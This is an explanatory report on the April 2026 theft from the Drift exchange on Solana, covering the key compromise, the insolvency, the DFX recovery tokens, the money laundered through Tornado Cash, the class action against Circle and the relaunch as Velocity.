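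A fixed limit on the rate of withdrawals might have been more reliable than a halt. If the program had let no more than 5% of the vault's $309 million leave in any hour, the attackers could have taken about $15 million an hour. Drift took almost two and a half hours to stop everything, enough time for three hourly allowances, or about $46 million. But the same limit would also have blocked honest users trying to withdraw their money.

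### Resolv and Bybit

Resolv, which issues a dollar-pegged token called USR, was robbed ten days before Drift. Gizmodo reports that an attacker gained control of one signing key, created nearly 80 million USR against a few hundred thousand dollars of collateral, and made about $25 million.

According to c4lvin, Resolv had no multisig for this power. Drift required two signatures and lost almost twelve times as much, though a second signature might have protected Resolv. Both programs let a privileged user create value from almost nothing, so a limit in each program could have reduced the loss however the attackers got the keys or signatures.

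The Resolv attacker made less than a third of the face value of the new tokens, probably because selling so many drove down the price. Drift's attackers avoided this problem by borrowing against CVT instead of selling it.

The Bybit theft is closer to Drift because thieves misled the signers in both cases. Blockaid lists Bybit as a case of a compromised interface. Adding signers does little good when they all see the same false screen. Checking the transaction on a separate system would have been more useful at Bybit, and probably at Drift.

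### The dispute over negligence

Ariel Givner, the lawyer who raised the question of civil negligence, wrote of Drift's team that "they failed their basic duty to protect the money they were managing". Other critics said that Drift should have kept the computers used for development and testing apart from the keys that controlled the exchange, according to Gizmodo. Omer Goldberg, the founder of the risk-management firm Chaos Labs, objected that one signer key had full control over markets, oracles and withdrawal limits, with no delay. (Goldberg also said that there was no multisig, which was true of the attackers' address but not of Drift's.)

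Rekt presents Givner as agreeing with ZachXBT, a well-known investigator of crypto thefts, who had said that teams were "very likely negligent" if they still fell for basic approaches through job adverts, email and video calls. But Drift's attackers met their targets in person and deposited more than $1 million, so the remark doesn't clearly apply to this attack.

Others were more worried about the rest of the industry. Patrick Collins, whom Rekt also quotes, called it the scariest hack of 2026 because it showed that meeting people in person is less of a safeguard than the industry had thought. Taylor Monahan, the investigator who posts as Tay, listed at least 40 DeFi platforms that she believes North Korean IT workers have infiltrated at some point, which would mean that many other teams also failed to recognise North Korean operatives.

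Both sides have a point, but mostly about different failures. The case against Drift is much stronger on its security settings than on its failure to spot the attackers. The six-month operation explains how the attackers could have won the trust of Drift's staff, and few small companies could reliably resist that. But it does not explain why two approvals were enough to hand over the exchange immediately. Drift chose those settings, although at least three of its peers reportedly had a timelock and the Bybit theft had shown 13 months earlier that signers could be fooled.

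For this to be negligence in law, the defendant must generally have owed the victim a duty of care, and it is not obvious who owed one here. Drift Labs wrote the software, the Foundation appointed the first Council, and the Council's members are anonymous. Hayden Adams, the founder of the exchange Uniswap, objected: "Admin key can drain all funds? CeFi." CeFi is centralised finance, in which a company looks after its customers' money. Givner's argument would be easier to make if a court saw Drift that way.

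As of early December 2026, there does not appear to be a public lawsuit against Drift over the theft. Drift users brought a class action against Circle instead, for failing to freeze stolen USDC. Gibbs Mura's *Drift Protocol Hack Lawsuit Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 11 May, names only two Circle companies as defendants. *Circle Says It's Not Liable To Crypto Users For Drift Hack* (Price, 2026) reported on 23 June that Circle had asked the federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case. Six days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief in support of dismissal. Its *McCollum v. Circle Internet Group, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

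The users' lawyers may have chosen Circle because it is a large public company, whereas Drift had lost most of its vault. Suing Drift could also have taken money from the business that was supposed to repay its users.

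## Why the exchange could not keep operating

After the theft, Drift was insolvent. It owed its users about $295 million and had less than $4 million to pay them with. Its users spent much of May arguing over how to divide what was left.

### Two figures for Drift's size

The attackers took a little over half of Drift's roughly $550 million in TVL, but 96% of the $309 million in its main vault. This left Drift with almost nothing to pay its traders and lenders, whereas an exchange that had lost half its money might have borrowed enough to keep operating.

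In May, users of Drift's governance forum were still asking about more than $200 million that DefiLlama showed on the platform. In the discussion of *DIP-10* (2026), a proposal to Drift's token holders about the remaining assets, one user found that the money was in a separate pool of staked SOL, which people lock up to help run the Solana network in return for rewards. This user didn't work for Drift and had asked two chatbots for help, but the arithmetic fits, since $550 million minus $309 million leaves $241 million. The staked SOL belonged to its depositors, so Drift couldn't use it to repay anyone else.

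The Next Web reported that total value locked (TVL) fell only to "under $300 million" within an hour. Most of what remained was in the staking pool.

Rekt tracked the vault's balance as it fell from $309 million to $41 million and then to just under $8 million. In May, Drift valued the remaining assets at about $3.8 million. The $295.7 million theft would have left about $13 million, so the theft alone does not explain the full decline. Other users borrowed and withdrew some of the money before the halt, and the remaining tokens probably lost value.

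### One cent on the dollar

Drift Protocol published a list of the remaining assets on 16 April, with about 50 entries, most of them tiny. The attackers had taken 23 million Fartcoin and left five, along with $141 in USDT. The only sizeable USDC entry, about $474,000, was for a market labelled USDC-1, which Drift apparently kept separate from the main pool. Much of the rest was in less widely used tokens, including 19.6 billion units of a joke currency called BONK and 8.7 million of Drift's own token, DRIFT.

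Drift couldn't have reopened the exchange the next morning because all its perpetual futures settled in USDC, and it had almost none to pay traders who closed a winning position. If it had allowed withdrawals, the first few users would have taken whatever was left.

Drift Protocol put users' verified losses at $295,426,725.97. The $3.8 million comes to 1.3 cents for each dollar lost. But by October the recovery pool held only 3.11 million USDT, or 1.05 cents per dollar. Falling prices or the cost of selling large amounts of thinly traded tokens could explain the difference.

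The payout for each recovery token (DFX) was very slightly lower still, at 1.04 cents. This is $3.11 million divided by the supply of about 299.5 million DFX reported in CoinGape's *DFX Goes Live* (2026). It matches the first redemptions, in which users exchanged 216,480 DFX for roughly 2,250 USDT, according to The Block. The supply is about 4 million larger than the verified losses. The extra tokens may have gone to users whose deposits the attackers had left behind, since Drift planned to put those deposits in the recovery pool too.

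The investment firm Arca described the recovery tokens as essentially bankruptcy claims in *DRIFT's "Recovery Token" is a Distressed Amortization Debt Vehicle* (2026). In an ordinary bankruptcy, a court applies rules about which creditors get paid first. Drift instead put its plan for the remaining assets to its token holders.

### Why Drift did not return the remaining deposits

Some users had deposited tokens that the attackers didn't take, and wanted them back. Drift replied that all the lending markets shared one pool, so it couldn't treat anyone's deposit separately.

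Suppose the pool has two users. Ann deposits $100 of USDC. Ben deposits $100 of BONK, borrows $50 of Ann's USDC and withdraws it. The pool now holds $50 of USDC and $100 of BONK. It owes Ann $100, and it owes Ben $50 after subtracting his loan.

A thief takes the $50 of USDC. If Drift returns Ben's BONK because nobody stole it, Ben leaves with $100 of BONK and the $50 he borrowed, and Ann gets nothing. If Drift first subtracts Ben's loan from what it owes him, it has $100 to cover claims of $150. Sharing that in proportion to their claims would give Ann $67 and Ben $33.

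*DIP-10* proposed a version of equal sharing in which the Drift Foundation would convert everything left in the pool to USDT, which would become the first money in the recovery pool.

Critics on the forum pointed out that the example is harder to apply to someone who had never borrowed. Drift had already worked out each account's position to calculate its losses, so it could have identified users who had deposited an untouched token and owed nothing. One critic called pooling everything "a policy decision to favour simplicity over distributional fairness".

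Two users who stood to gain from an exception argued against it. One, who had no loans and held some tokens that the attackers had left, argued that the attackers had chosen tokens they could easily sell, which had nothing to do with how much any depositor deserved to recover. The other compared the pool to a barn where several farmers store grain. If a thief takes the barley, this user argued, the farmer who brought wheat still owns a share of the barn rather than particular sacks.

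The case for sharing the losses is stronger, because every depositor had earned interest from the same pool and any of their tokens could have been lent out, though the critics were right that Drift had a choice. The decision made a large difference only to the small group who held untouched tokens. Someone with $1,000 in one of those tokens might have recovered most of it under an exception, but got about $10 without one. Someone who had lost $1,000 in USDC gained about $10 because the losses were shared.

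The forum discussion doesn't include the result of a vote on DIP-10, but the Foundation evidently went ahead with the conversion, since the recovery pool opened with USDT from the exchange's own assets.

### The insurance fund

Drift's Insurance Fund held about $20 million, roughly five times the assets left in the lending pool. Much of the fund's money came from users called stakers.

Drift's update of 16 April said the fund was for "trading-related bankruptcies" and gave borrowers with too little collateral as an example. That wording could cover the attackers, whose collateral was almost worthless, but the fund was meant to pay out only after an account went bankrupt. The attackers' account appeared able to cover its debt while the false price feed valued CVT at about $1.

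Drift said on 20 May that it had paused the exchange before the losses went through the normal liquidation or bankruptcy process, according to AMBCrypto's *Drift says Insurance Fund deposits remain safe after exploit backlash*. If someone had corrected the price of CVT while the program was still running, the account would have become bankrupt and the insurance fund might have paid out everything it had.

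Drift changed its position on the stakers' money twice in five weeks. On 16 April it said stakers would get their money back at the relaunch. On 5 May it said token holders would vote on whether to return the money or add it to the recovery pool, and Arca counted the whole $20 million as a future contribution. On 20 May Drift again said stakers could withdraw at the relaunch.

The promised vote doesn't appear to have taken place. The Drift Foundation's forum lists several user threads about the fund but no formal proposal. In one thread, titled *Vote*, a user asked for a ballot with only two choices, refunding the stakers or returning the fund to its original use.

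Contributors to that thread argued that stakers had agreed to cover failed trades, not a takeover of the exchange, and that nobody would stake again if Drift took their money. Others threatened to sue. Taking the $20 million insurance fund would have wiped out the stakers and still left everyone else with less than a tenth of what they had lost, though protecting it may seem odd when other users received a cent on the dollar.

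Drift owned part of the fund. One user in *Insurance Fund Withdrawals* looked at the blockchain and put this part at $8 million or more, and another estimated it at $6.56 million. The table shows what each option would have added to the initial $3.8 million.

| Money in the recovery pool | Total | Cents per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining assets only | $3.8 million | 1.3 |
| With Drift's part of the fund, lower estimate | $10.4 million | 3.5 |
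| With Drift's part of the fund, higher estimate | $11.8 million | 4.0 |
| With the whole fund | $23.8 million | 8.1 |

Drift's own share of the insurance fund could have roughly tripled the first payout without taking anything from stakers. SolanaFloor's *Drift Insurance Fund to Open For Withdrawals at Protocol Relaunch* reports that Drift decided to spend it on the relaunch instead, and that some users objected. The relaunch could still benefit them if the exchange then earned more than it had spent on reopening.

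On 19 June, MEXC's *Drift Protocol DFX Token Checker Live* (2026) reported that stakers would be able to claim "in the coming weeks". Claims had probably opened by 14 July, when a user started a forum thread about a failed claim. DFX claims didn't open until the autumn.

### The DRIFT token and the staff

Drift's voting token fell about 40% on the day of the attack (*DRIFT Token Crashes 40% After Protocol Exploited for About $280mn*, 2026) and had lost 70% of its value by mid-April (COINTURK, *Drift Protocol'e 147,5 milyon dolarlık yeni paket, USDT ile vites artırdı*). It traded at just under four cents on 5 May (DL News, *Drift to issue 'recovery tokens' in wake of $295m hack*), and a price display on MEXC's June article shows 1.6 cents.

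The fall in DRIFT's price ruled out selling tokens to cover users' losses. At four cents each, all one billion tokens would have been worth $40 million, less than 14% of those losses, and selling a large number would have pushed the price lower. The fall didn't directly take money out of the business, because DRIFT gave its holders no claim on the exchange's revenue.

Guavy's *Solana-Based Drift Protocol Faces Scrutiny After $285M Hack*, a machine-written news item, reports that a wallet linked to the team moved $2.44 million of DRIFT to two exchanges after the theft. Observers took this as a sign of selling, although a transfer to an exchange doesn't prove a sale. Rekt cites the security company Immunefi's finding that 83% of hacked platforms' tokens never return to their earlier price.

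Drift also cut costs, but it doesn't appear to have said how many people, if any, lost their jobs. In its May plan, it mentioned only "internal hard decisions to restructure and operate as lean as possible".

Drift had little room in its budget even before the attack. In December 2025, token holders were considering monthly payments to developers that would have totaled $18 million a year. Drift's revenue for all of 2025 was $19 million, according to DL News.

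### Losses at other platforms

At least 20 other platforms reported disruption, pauses or losses, according to Rekt. DeFi platforms often deposit money in one another, so people can lose money because of an exchange they have never used.

The hack also affected users of Carrot, a yield aggregator, which moves deposits between platforms in search of a better return. BlockEden.xyz's *Carrot Protocol's Shutdown Just Proved DeFi's Composability Was a Contagion Vector* (2026) explains that two of Carrot's products, Boost and Turbo, sent users' money to vaults connected to Drift. Carrot lost about $8 million of its $16 million in deposits, although nobody had broken into its own programs or stolen its keys.

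Carrot announced on 30 April that it was closing and called the hack's effect on its operations "catastrophic", according to AMBCrypto's *Carrot shuts down weeks after Drift exploit slashed protocol value*. It gave users until 14 May to withdraw from its Boost, Turbo and CRT products. After that, it would begin closing positions and repaying the loans behind them (deleveraging).

An aggregator can survive a loss that its users bear, but it needs deposits to earn fees. Carrot had lost half of its deposits at once, and many of the remaining users would probably have left too.

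Carrot's users may also find it harder to claim compensation. Drift gives DFX to whoever controls the wallet that held the Drift account on 1 April. For money that went through Carrot, that wallet presumably belonged to Carrot or one of the vaults, so its users may have to rely on a project that closed five months before claims opened.

### How much the closure added to the damage

The theft was enough to make Drift insolvent even without the closure. Drift had survived a $14.5 million shortfall in 2022, equal to about nine months of its 2025 revenue. The 2026 losses were equal to more than 15 years of revenue at the 2025 rate.

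At the 2025 rate, Drift would have earned about $9 million between the attack and the full reopening on 21 September, only 3% of what the attackers took. Drift also had little choice about stopping, since money was probably still leaving the exchange when it stopped.

The closure also hurt Drift by sending traders to other exchanges. By late May, while Drift was offline, trading in perpetual futures on Solana had reached daily and weekly records, according to SolanaFloor. Some of that trading came from people collecting points in the hope of receiving free tokens, so Drift wouldn't have won all of it. Drift's business had also been shrinking before the attack. Rekt reports that its TVL had fallen by $1 billion from its October 2025 peak.

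Losing those traders mattered because Drift planned to repay users largely from future revenue. SolanaFloor's *Tether leads 150m Drift recovery plan after Circle refused freeze stolen funds* reported early doubts that Drift could ever earn enough. DL News estimated that repayment would take nearly eight years, even with all the outside money Tether and other partners had promised. That estimate assumes revenue returns to its 2025 level and all of it goes to users, leaving nothing to pay the developers.

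Velocity's first reported revenue was far below the 2025 average of about $52,000 a day. After a day of payments in October, the recovery pool had received 31 USDT from Velocity's revenue, according to The Block. Velocity pays in at least 60% of its net revenue, so it had earned at most about $52 in net revenue. One day is a very small sample, and the two figures may not measure revenue in the same way. But if revenue stayed near $52 a day, users would have to rely almost entirely on outside support and any stolen money that investigators recovered.

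## Where the stolen money went and why little was frozen

The attackers turned nearly everything they took from Drift into ether (ETH), which has no issuer who can freeze it. Most of the money reached Ethereum through a transfer service that Circle runs, over about six hours during the US working day. By the end of September, companies had stopped about $9.2 million, or 3% of the loss, from getting away.

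### From Solana to Ethereum

The attackers first swapped stolen tokens for USDC on Solana. They used Jupiter and several other exchanges and passed the money through at least four layers of wallets, according to c4lvin. The issuer of cbBTC could have frozen that token, but c4lvin thinks the attackers swapped it first.

The attackers then moved more than $230 million in USDC to Ethereum through Circle's Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol (CCTP). Only $71.4 million of what they stole was USDC, so at least $159 million of this came from selling other tokens, which is about what the stolen JLP was worth.

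The *Amended Class Action Complaint* (Roddy, Rivas and colleagues, 2026), which Drift users' lawyers filed against Circle, explains how CCTP works:

1. CCTP "burns", or destroys, the user's USDC on Solana.
2. Circle's Iris system issues an attestation, which authorises the release of new USDC on the other blockchain.
3. CCTP creates the same amount of USDC on Ethereum.

Without the attestation, the transfer fails. The attackers got more than 100 transfers through.

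The attackers sent some of the money by other routes. Rekt reports that they moved SOL through Chainflip, another service for swapping between blockchains, and c4lvin also saw them use the bridges Wormhole and Mayan. They used the money that reached Ethereum to buy ether. c4lvin recorded purchases of 19,913 ETH for about $42.6 million, or roughly $2,140 each.

Rekt says the CCTP transfers took six hours, while the users' lawyers say moving the money took eight. The lawyers start from 11:15 a.m. Eastern time, 50 minutes before the attackers took control of Drift. Someone probably mistook Central time for Eastern, since 11:15 a.m. Central is 16:15 UTC, ten minutes after the takeover.

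The end time is more plausible. The original *Class Action Complaint* (Roddy, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) puts it about four hours after Drift announced that it had suspended withdrawals, which would be around 23:00 UTC, about seven hours after the theft. According to Specter, an investigator whom Rekt cites, the attackers left the USDC idle for one to three hours before moving it, so six hours of transfers is consistent with that end time.

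### What the attackers still hold

In early May, Drift Protocol counted about 130,259 ETH in four wallets. The attackers have since sent more than a third of it to the mixer Tornado Cash.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | ETH left in the known wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | Drift reports the holdings of four wallets | 130,259 |
| Late July | One wallet sends 23,094 ETH to Tornado Cash | 107,165 |
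| 20 October | About 25,700 ETH goes to Tornado Cash | About 81,465 |

The July amount and the 107,165 ETH come from the Drift Foundation's September update, as reported by The Block. Together they equal the May figure, so the other three wallets had probably not moved anything in between. The October transfer comes from *Drift Hacker Moves $61M in Ether Through Tornado Cash* (Stone, 2026), and the last balance was calculated by subtraction.

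*A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) gives a slightly higher balance of 81,864 ETH, worth about $195 million. This differs from the result of the subtraction by about 400 ETH, possibly because of a mistyped digit.

Barrington's article of 18 November, which describes the hacker as "moving again", appears to be about the transfer of 20 October rather than a new one. The amount, the two-hour burst and the two months of silence before it all match. As of early December, there appear to be no reports of a later transfer.

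The dollar values can be misleading because the price of ether changes. The Foundation valued the 107,165 ETH at nearly $286 million in September, only slightly less than the $293 million at which Drift valued the much larger holding in May.

The attackers seem to have paid about $2,140 per ETH, so their 130,259 ETH cost about $279 million, or 94% of what they stole. They moved $230 million through CCTP and got most of the rest out by other routes. This contradicts the common claim, reported by DL News (2026), that they escaped with just $230 million, and the users' lawyers' claim that other companies saved the rest.

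### What the freezes and delays caught

Companies stopped some of the money in two ways. An issuer can freeze its own token so that the holder can't move it. A bridge can hold a transfer, so that the money has left one blockchain but the recipient can't collect it on the other.

The table lists the amounts that Drift and the users' lawyers have identified, with bitcoin and ether valued at their prices on the day of the theft.

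| Asset | How it was stopped | Amount | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDC | Freeze on three CCTP transfers | 3.36 million | $3.4 million |
| WBTC, a form of bitcoin | Delay at Wormhole | 59.37 | $4.1 million |
| WETH | Delay at Wormhole | 557.90 | $1.2 million |
| USDY, an interest-bearing dollar token | Freeze by its issuer, Ondo Finance | About 477,000 | $0.5 million |
| Total | | | $9.2 million |

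This total matches the $9.2 million that the Foundation reported as frozen at the end of September. The match could be a coincidence, since The Block's report did not break down the Foundation's figure. But if the Foundation was counting the same four items, the attackers still could not access the Wormhole money two months after the delay was due to end in late July.

Ondo froze nearly all the USDY that the attackers took, though the amount was small. The USDC freeze covered only about 1.5% of what went through CCTP.

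None of this money had reached Drift's users by the end of September. Drift wanted a seizure warrant for the USDC so that the frozen coins could be destroyed and new ones issued to the exchange. The Foundation hopes to put all of the money into the recovery pool once law enforcement releases it.

To recover the rest, Drift is relying partly on a bounty. In early May it offered 10% of any assets someone helped recover, in a programme it set up with Bybit and other partners. It had already sent blockchain messages to the four wallets, asking whoever controlled them to get in touch. At the October price, 10% of the remaining ether would be worth about $19 million.

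A bounty hunter can do little about ether in a thief's wallet. The best chance of freezing it comes when the thief sends it to an exchange that will hold it, or swaps it for a token whose issuer can freeze it. Drift said in May that exchanges had flagged the four wallets, but sending the ether through Tornado Cash first makes it harder for an exchange to recognise.

### Whether Circle should have frozen the USDC

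Circle could have refused the attestations, blocked the attackers' wallets from CCTP or frozen their USDC on either blockchain. The investigator ZachXBT complained that "Circle was asleep" while the money moved for hours during the daytime in the United States.

Circle had some warning. The users' lawyers quote a public message in which Mert Mumtaz, the Helius chief executive, asked someone from Circle to contact him "asap" about a potentially large exploit. They give the time as 12:15 p.m. Eastern, which is probably the same time-zone mistake, since 12:15 p.m. Central (17:15 UTC) fits the other evidence on when he raised the alarm.

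If the transfers ended at about 23:00 UTC, Circle had nearly six hours to act after Mumtaz's message and almost five after Drift's warning. No one has published a breakdown of how much had crossed by then. If the attackers moved the money at a steady rate from 17:00, about $185 million had yet to cross when Drift posted its warning.

Other companies reacted sooner. SwapKit, which makes tools for bridges, switched off its connection to Solana before Drift said anything. USDT0, a bridge for Tether's dollar token, also paused, and later boasted that "not a single compromised dollar" had passed through it. That is weak evidence that the pause stopped anything, because the attackers, in Specter's view, had deliberately avoided USDT.

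Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, defended the company at a conference in Seoul about two weeks after the theft. He said Circle restricts its services only under a court order, and that letting a private company decide for itself would create a "moral quandary".

Critics pointed out that Circle had frozen 16 business wallets on 23 March, nine days before the theft. According to Rekt, the wallets belonged to exchanges, casinos, foreign-exchange firms and other businesses, and had nothing to do with Drift. Circle unfroze one of the wallets three days later.

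Those freezes show that Circle was technically able to freeze funds, but not that it broke its own rule, because they were connected to a sealed federal lawsuit. The lawyers' other examples are mostly of Circle failing to act. They say it refused to freeze USDC from a $13 million theft at SwapNet even when law enforcement asked. Such a refusal would be harsh, but consistent with waiting for a court order.

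The lawyers also quote a Circle agreement that lets the company suspend accounts "in its sole and absolute discretion". But that agreement covers customers who get new USDC directly from Circle, and anyone can hold USDC without being such a customer.

CryptoPotato's *Analyst Defends Circle's No-Freeze Stance on $280M Drift Hack Funds* sets out the case for waiting, as made by Lorenzo Valente of the investment firm ARK Invest. Valente argued that:

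- The attack was a market or oracle exploit, which can be hard to tell apart from aggressive but legal trading.
- If Circle froze money on its own judgement, bridges, exchanges and wallets would start doing the same.
- Institutions use USDC because Circle can't take away their balance without due process.
- Stolen tokens quickly pass to innocent traders, who could sue if Circle froze them.
- ZachXBT had criticised Circle for freezing too readily in March and then for not freezing in April.

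The first point is weak here because the attackers used a false price only after taking over the exchange with misused approvals, which no legal trading strategy involves. The point about innocent traders became much stronger once the attackers had sold their USDC for ether. Before that, the USDC sat in their own wallets for an hour or more, and a freeze then would have hurt few other people, if any.

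The due process argument is the most serious. A company that can freeze anyone's dollars at the request of a well-known account on X will sometimes freeze the wrong person's. But getting a court order against unknown thieves within six hours is very difficult, so requiring one will usually let fast thieves get away with the money. c4lvin suggests a compromise, a way to hold CCTP transfers temporarily within an hour or two of an alarm. A short hold would have delayed an innocent user, but it might have given Drift's lawyers a chance to reach a judge.

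The GENIUS Act became US law in July 2025, and its requirements are due to take effect by January 2027. Rekt, which mistakenly called it a proposed framework, suggested it could eventually change what Circle has to do. The Act requires issuers of dollar tokens to be able to freeze them and to obey lawful orders to do so. That is close to what Circle says it already does, so the Act would probably not have forced it to freeze tokens on 1 April without an order.

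After thieves robbed Binance on 29 October, Circle froze far more, over $1.1 billion in USDC, and the US Justice Department filed a case on 23 November to take ownership of the money, according to Stone (2026), in *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers*. The court had not ruled at the time. Thompson (2026), in *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack*, notes that Circle's freeze faces scrutiny in court.

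If Circle froze that money before it had an order, it has relaxed the policy that Allaire defended in April. If it waited for an order, the authorities can evidently get one fast enough to freeze stolen money, at least for a $6 billion theft.

### The lawsuit against Circle

Joshua McCollum, a Drift user from Missouri who lost about $23,500, sued Circle on 14 April. An amended complaint in May added six plaintiffs, and the seven together lost about $1.46 million. They want to represent everyone whose stolen crypto went through CCTP, and they accuse Circle of aiding and abetting the theft and of negligence.

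In the April version, the lawyers wrote that Circle "did nothing" as the attackers moved the money. In the May version, they dropped that phrase and wrote that Circle had "burned and minted" over $230 million for the attackers and authenticated every transfer.

The law usually treats helping a wrongdoer very differently from failing to stop one. According to Price, Circle argued in its motion to dismiss that allegations of inaction can't support the claims.

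To be liable for aiding and abetting, a defendant must both know about the wrong and substantially assist it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no amount of knowledge can make up for a lack of assistance, and compares Circle to a telephone company that learns criminals are using its lines. It relies heavily on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided terrorists who used its platform.

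The users have a stronger response to this than the Chamber acknowledges. Their lawyers allege that Circle learned of one particular theft while it was happening, and Circle, unlike a phone company connecting calls, has to approve each transfer. But if Iris issues attestations automatically to everyone, Circle had little choice in approving the attackers' transfers, and its role looks more like the neutral service that the Supreme Court protected. The Chamber also says that no Massachusetts court has found substantial assistance where a company with no special duty to the victim merely failed to intervene.

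In the negligence claim, the users' lawyers argue that Circle owed them a duty of care because the harm was foreseeable and Circle was in a unique position to prevent it. This claim doesn't require the users to show that Circle meant to help. The lawyers also point to federal rules that require money transmitters to report suspicious transactions. But a duty to report a transfer doesn't include a duty to block it, and a report to the government would not by itself have stopped the money.

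Jacob Robinson, a legal commentator quoted by CryptoPotato, doubts the suit will succeed but thinks a win could put anyone who runs a bridge at risk. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on Circle's motion.

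## The relaunch as Velocity and what users have been repaid

Drift planned to repay its users by reopening the exchange and paying most of its revenue into a recovery pool, with up to $147.5 million of outside money to help. By 2 October, users had collected a total of about 2,250 USDT, and the pool had received nothing from Tether, the largest backer, according to The Block.

### What Tether and the partners promised

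Under the mid-April rescue package, Tether, which issues USDT, would provide up to $127.5 million, and other partners up to $20 million. Drift Protocol listed three kinds of support: a $100 million credit facility tied to revenue, a grant, and loans to market makers, which constantly offer to buy and sell so that other traders can get a price.

Drift didn't give the size of the grant. In May, Drift Protocol put Tether's market-making facility at $20 million. If that is part of the $127.5 million, only $7.5 million is left for the grant. (The partners' $20 million is separate from this facility, although the amounts are the same.)

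Kubinec (2026), in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*, wrote that Tether had "put up" the money. Drift was more tentative in its press release, saying that Tether "is proposed to contribute" up to that amount. By May, this had become a commitment of "up to" the same sum.

The form of repayment matters a lot to someone waiting for it. Suppose an exchange owes its users $100 and can pay them $10 a year, so repayment would normally take ten years.

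- With a $50 grant, the users are repaid in five years and the exchange owes nobody anything.
- With a $50 loan, the users could also be repaid in five years, but the exchange then owes the lender $50 plus interest. If the lender wants its money back at the same time, the users may wait nearly as long as before.
- With a commitment to match the exchange's payments up to $50, the users get $20 a year and are repaid in five years. But if the exchange earns nothing, they get nothing from the backer either.

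Most of Tether's package seems to combine a loan with a matching commitment. Drift said in May that Tether's payments would depend on the exchange's revenue in the previous quarter, and Arca described this as a quarterly match. Tether would therefore pay least when the exchange was doing badly. Drift does not appear to have published the loan's interest rate or said whether Tether gets its money back before users are fully repaid.

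The loans to market makers don't go to users, so at most $107.5 million of Tether's money could reach them. 0xngmi of DefiLlama said the arrangement looked "closer to a plan where users recover their hacked amounts by trading on drift", according to Protos' *Tether challenges USDC Solana hegemony with $127.5M Drift bailout*. That fairly describes the revenue share and the match, though the grant and the partners' money could reduce the amount that trading has to cover.

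### What Tether gets in return

Drift agreed to replace USDC with USDT as its settlement currency. USDT is much larger than USDC worldwide, at about $185 billion against $78 billion, but it was much smaller on Solana, at about $3 billion against $8.1 billion. Tether, which issues USDT, said the switch would bring over more than 128,000 users and 35 teams building on Drift, according to Protos. Those figures date from before the exchange closed, and many of the users may not come back.

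Tether earns interest on the reserves behind USDT, much of which it keeps in US government debt. But the interest from Velocity's deposits alone would not justify the package. If Velocity's users held $100 million in USDT and the reserves earned 4%, Tether would earn $4 million a year and take more than 30 years to recover $127.5 million. The deal makes more sense if Tether expects Velocity to repay most of the money or other Solana platforms to follow.

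It also got good publicity while Drift's users were angry with Circle. Kubinec quotes Nicky Scannella of the marketing group Superteam USA, who swapped $45,000 of USDC for USDT and compared the swap to voting. Few people seem to have done the same at first, since the supply of each token on Solana barely changed the next day.

### A late relaunch under new management

In May, Drift was aiming to relaunch by the end of June. It missed that date, and on 1 July it announced that it was rebranding as Velocity and would open a private beta within days, according to The Defiant's *Drift Protocol Rebrands to Velocity DEX Ahead of Relaunch*. Velocity stayed limited to approved users until 21 September, nearly 12 weeks after the original target.

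The security review explains at least part of the delay. OtterSec examined the new code from 19 June to 20 July and issued its final report on 3 September, according to Solana Compass, a directory of Solana projects. Drift had promised not to relaunch without an audit, so it could hardly have opened to everyone in June.

Solana Compass says Velocity opened on 29 September. Blockworks says it opened on 21 September, when it removed its whitelist, and cites an article on Solana Compass's own site. The later date is probably the date of the public announcement.

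Cindy Leow, one of Drift's founders, stepped down on 29 September, two days before users could claim their recovery tokens. She said Velocity "needs operators who can take it from one to ten". Her co-founder David Lu stayed on to work with the Drift Foundation on recovering the stolen assets. Noah Prince, whom Drift hired in June from the wireless network Helium, leads work on the code. The new managers include people from Binance and Trust Wallet.

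Users now depend on both the Foundation, which runs the recovery scheme, and Lumen Collective Ltd, which Velocity's terms of use name as the operator. Most of the scheme's steady income has to come from Velocity.

### The security promises and what Velocity runs

Velocity is a fork of Drift, meaning its developers modified a copy of the old program. The table compares what Drift promised in April and May with what Blockworks and Solana Compass reported in the autumn.

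| Promise | What Velocity has | Was it kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A new program address and new keys | A new address, with keys that Velocity says it replaced | Yes for the address, which anyone can check |
| Timelocks on all critical administrative actions | Three tiers of admin keys ("cold", "warm" and "hot"), with a timelock on warm changes | At least partly |
| A community-governed multisig with outside members | Outside security parties among the signers who approve code changes | Partly, by Velocity's own account |
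| Two independent audits before relaunch | One new audit, by OtterSec, published on 17 September | Apparently not in full |
| No durable nonces for signers | No published details | Unclear |
| Fewer products and types of collateral | Four types of collateral, and no strategy vaults | Yes |

The cold keys control changes to the program, while another group sets the day-to-day rules. Velocity also has a pause key that can stop the exchange immediately in an emergency like the one in 2022, but can't restart it. Someone who stole the pause key could use it to stop trading but not to take money.

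The smaller range of collateral should also help. Velocity accepts USDT, SOL and one form each of bitcoin and ether, and takes its prices from Pyth. Administrators can still change price feeds and open markets, so attackers could in principle repeat the CVT attack, but they would have to get past the new keys and any delay before someone used the pause key.

The audit is narrower than the "full audit" of the new code that Drift promised in April. OtterSec checked only what Velocity's developers had changed since the fork. For the rest of the code, Velocity relies on older audits by Trail of Bits and Neodyme. No audit covers its live settings or admin keys, which is where the April attack succeeded. OtterSec had also agreed to help redesign the code, so it was partly checking work it had advised on.

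Asymmetric, the other firm Drift named when it promised two audits, was there mainly to advise on operational security and does not appear to have published a report. A separate review of Velocity by the Solana Foundation's STRIDE team was still under way in the autumn.

OtterSec reported 154 findings, none of them critical, according to Coin Insider. The insurance fund fault that halted trading in November came to light about ten weeks after Velocity published the report. The fault let the fund pay out beyond its intended limits. Velocity said no users lost money, but did not say whether anyone had taken money from the insurance fund.

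Velocity found the flaw on 25 November and had deployed new code by the 26th, so any timelock on code changes must be shorter than 48 hours or have an exception for emergencies. An exception is reasonable, since users can't trade while they wait for a repair. But whoever controls it could also install harmful code without waiting, so its safety depends on how many people have to approve its use.

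### How DFX works

Each user gets one recovery token, called DFX, for every dollar of verified loss. Its value in the recovery scheme is:

redemption price = USDT in the recovery pool ÷ outstanding DFX

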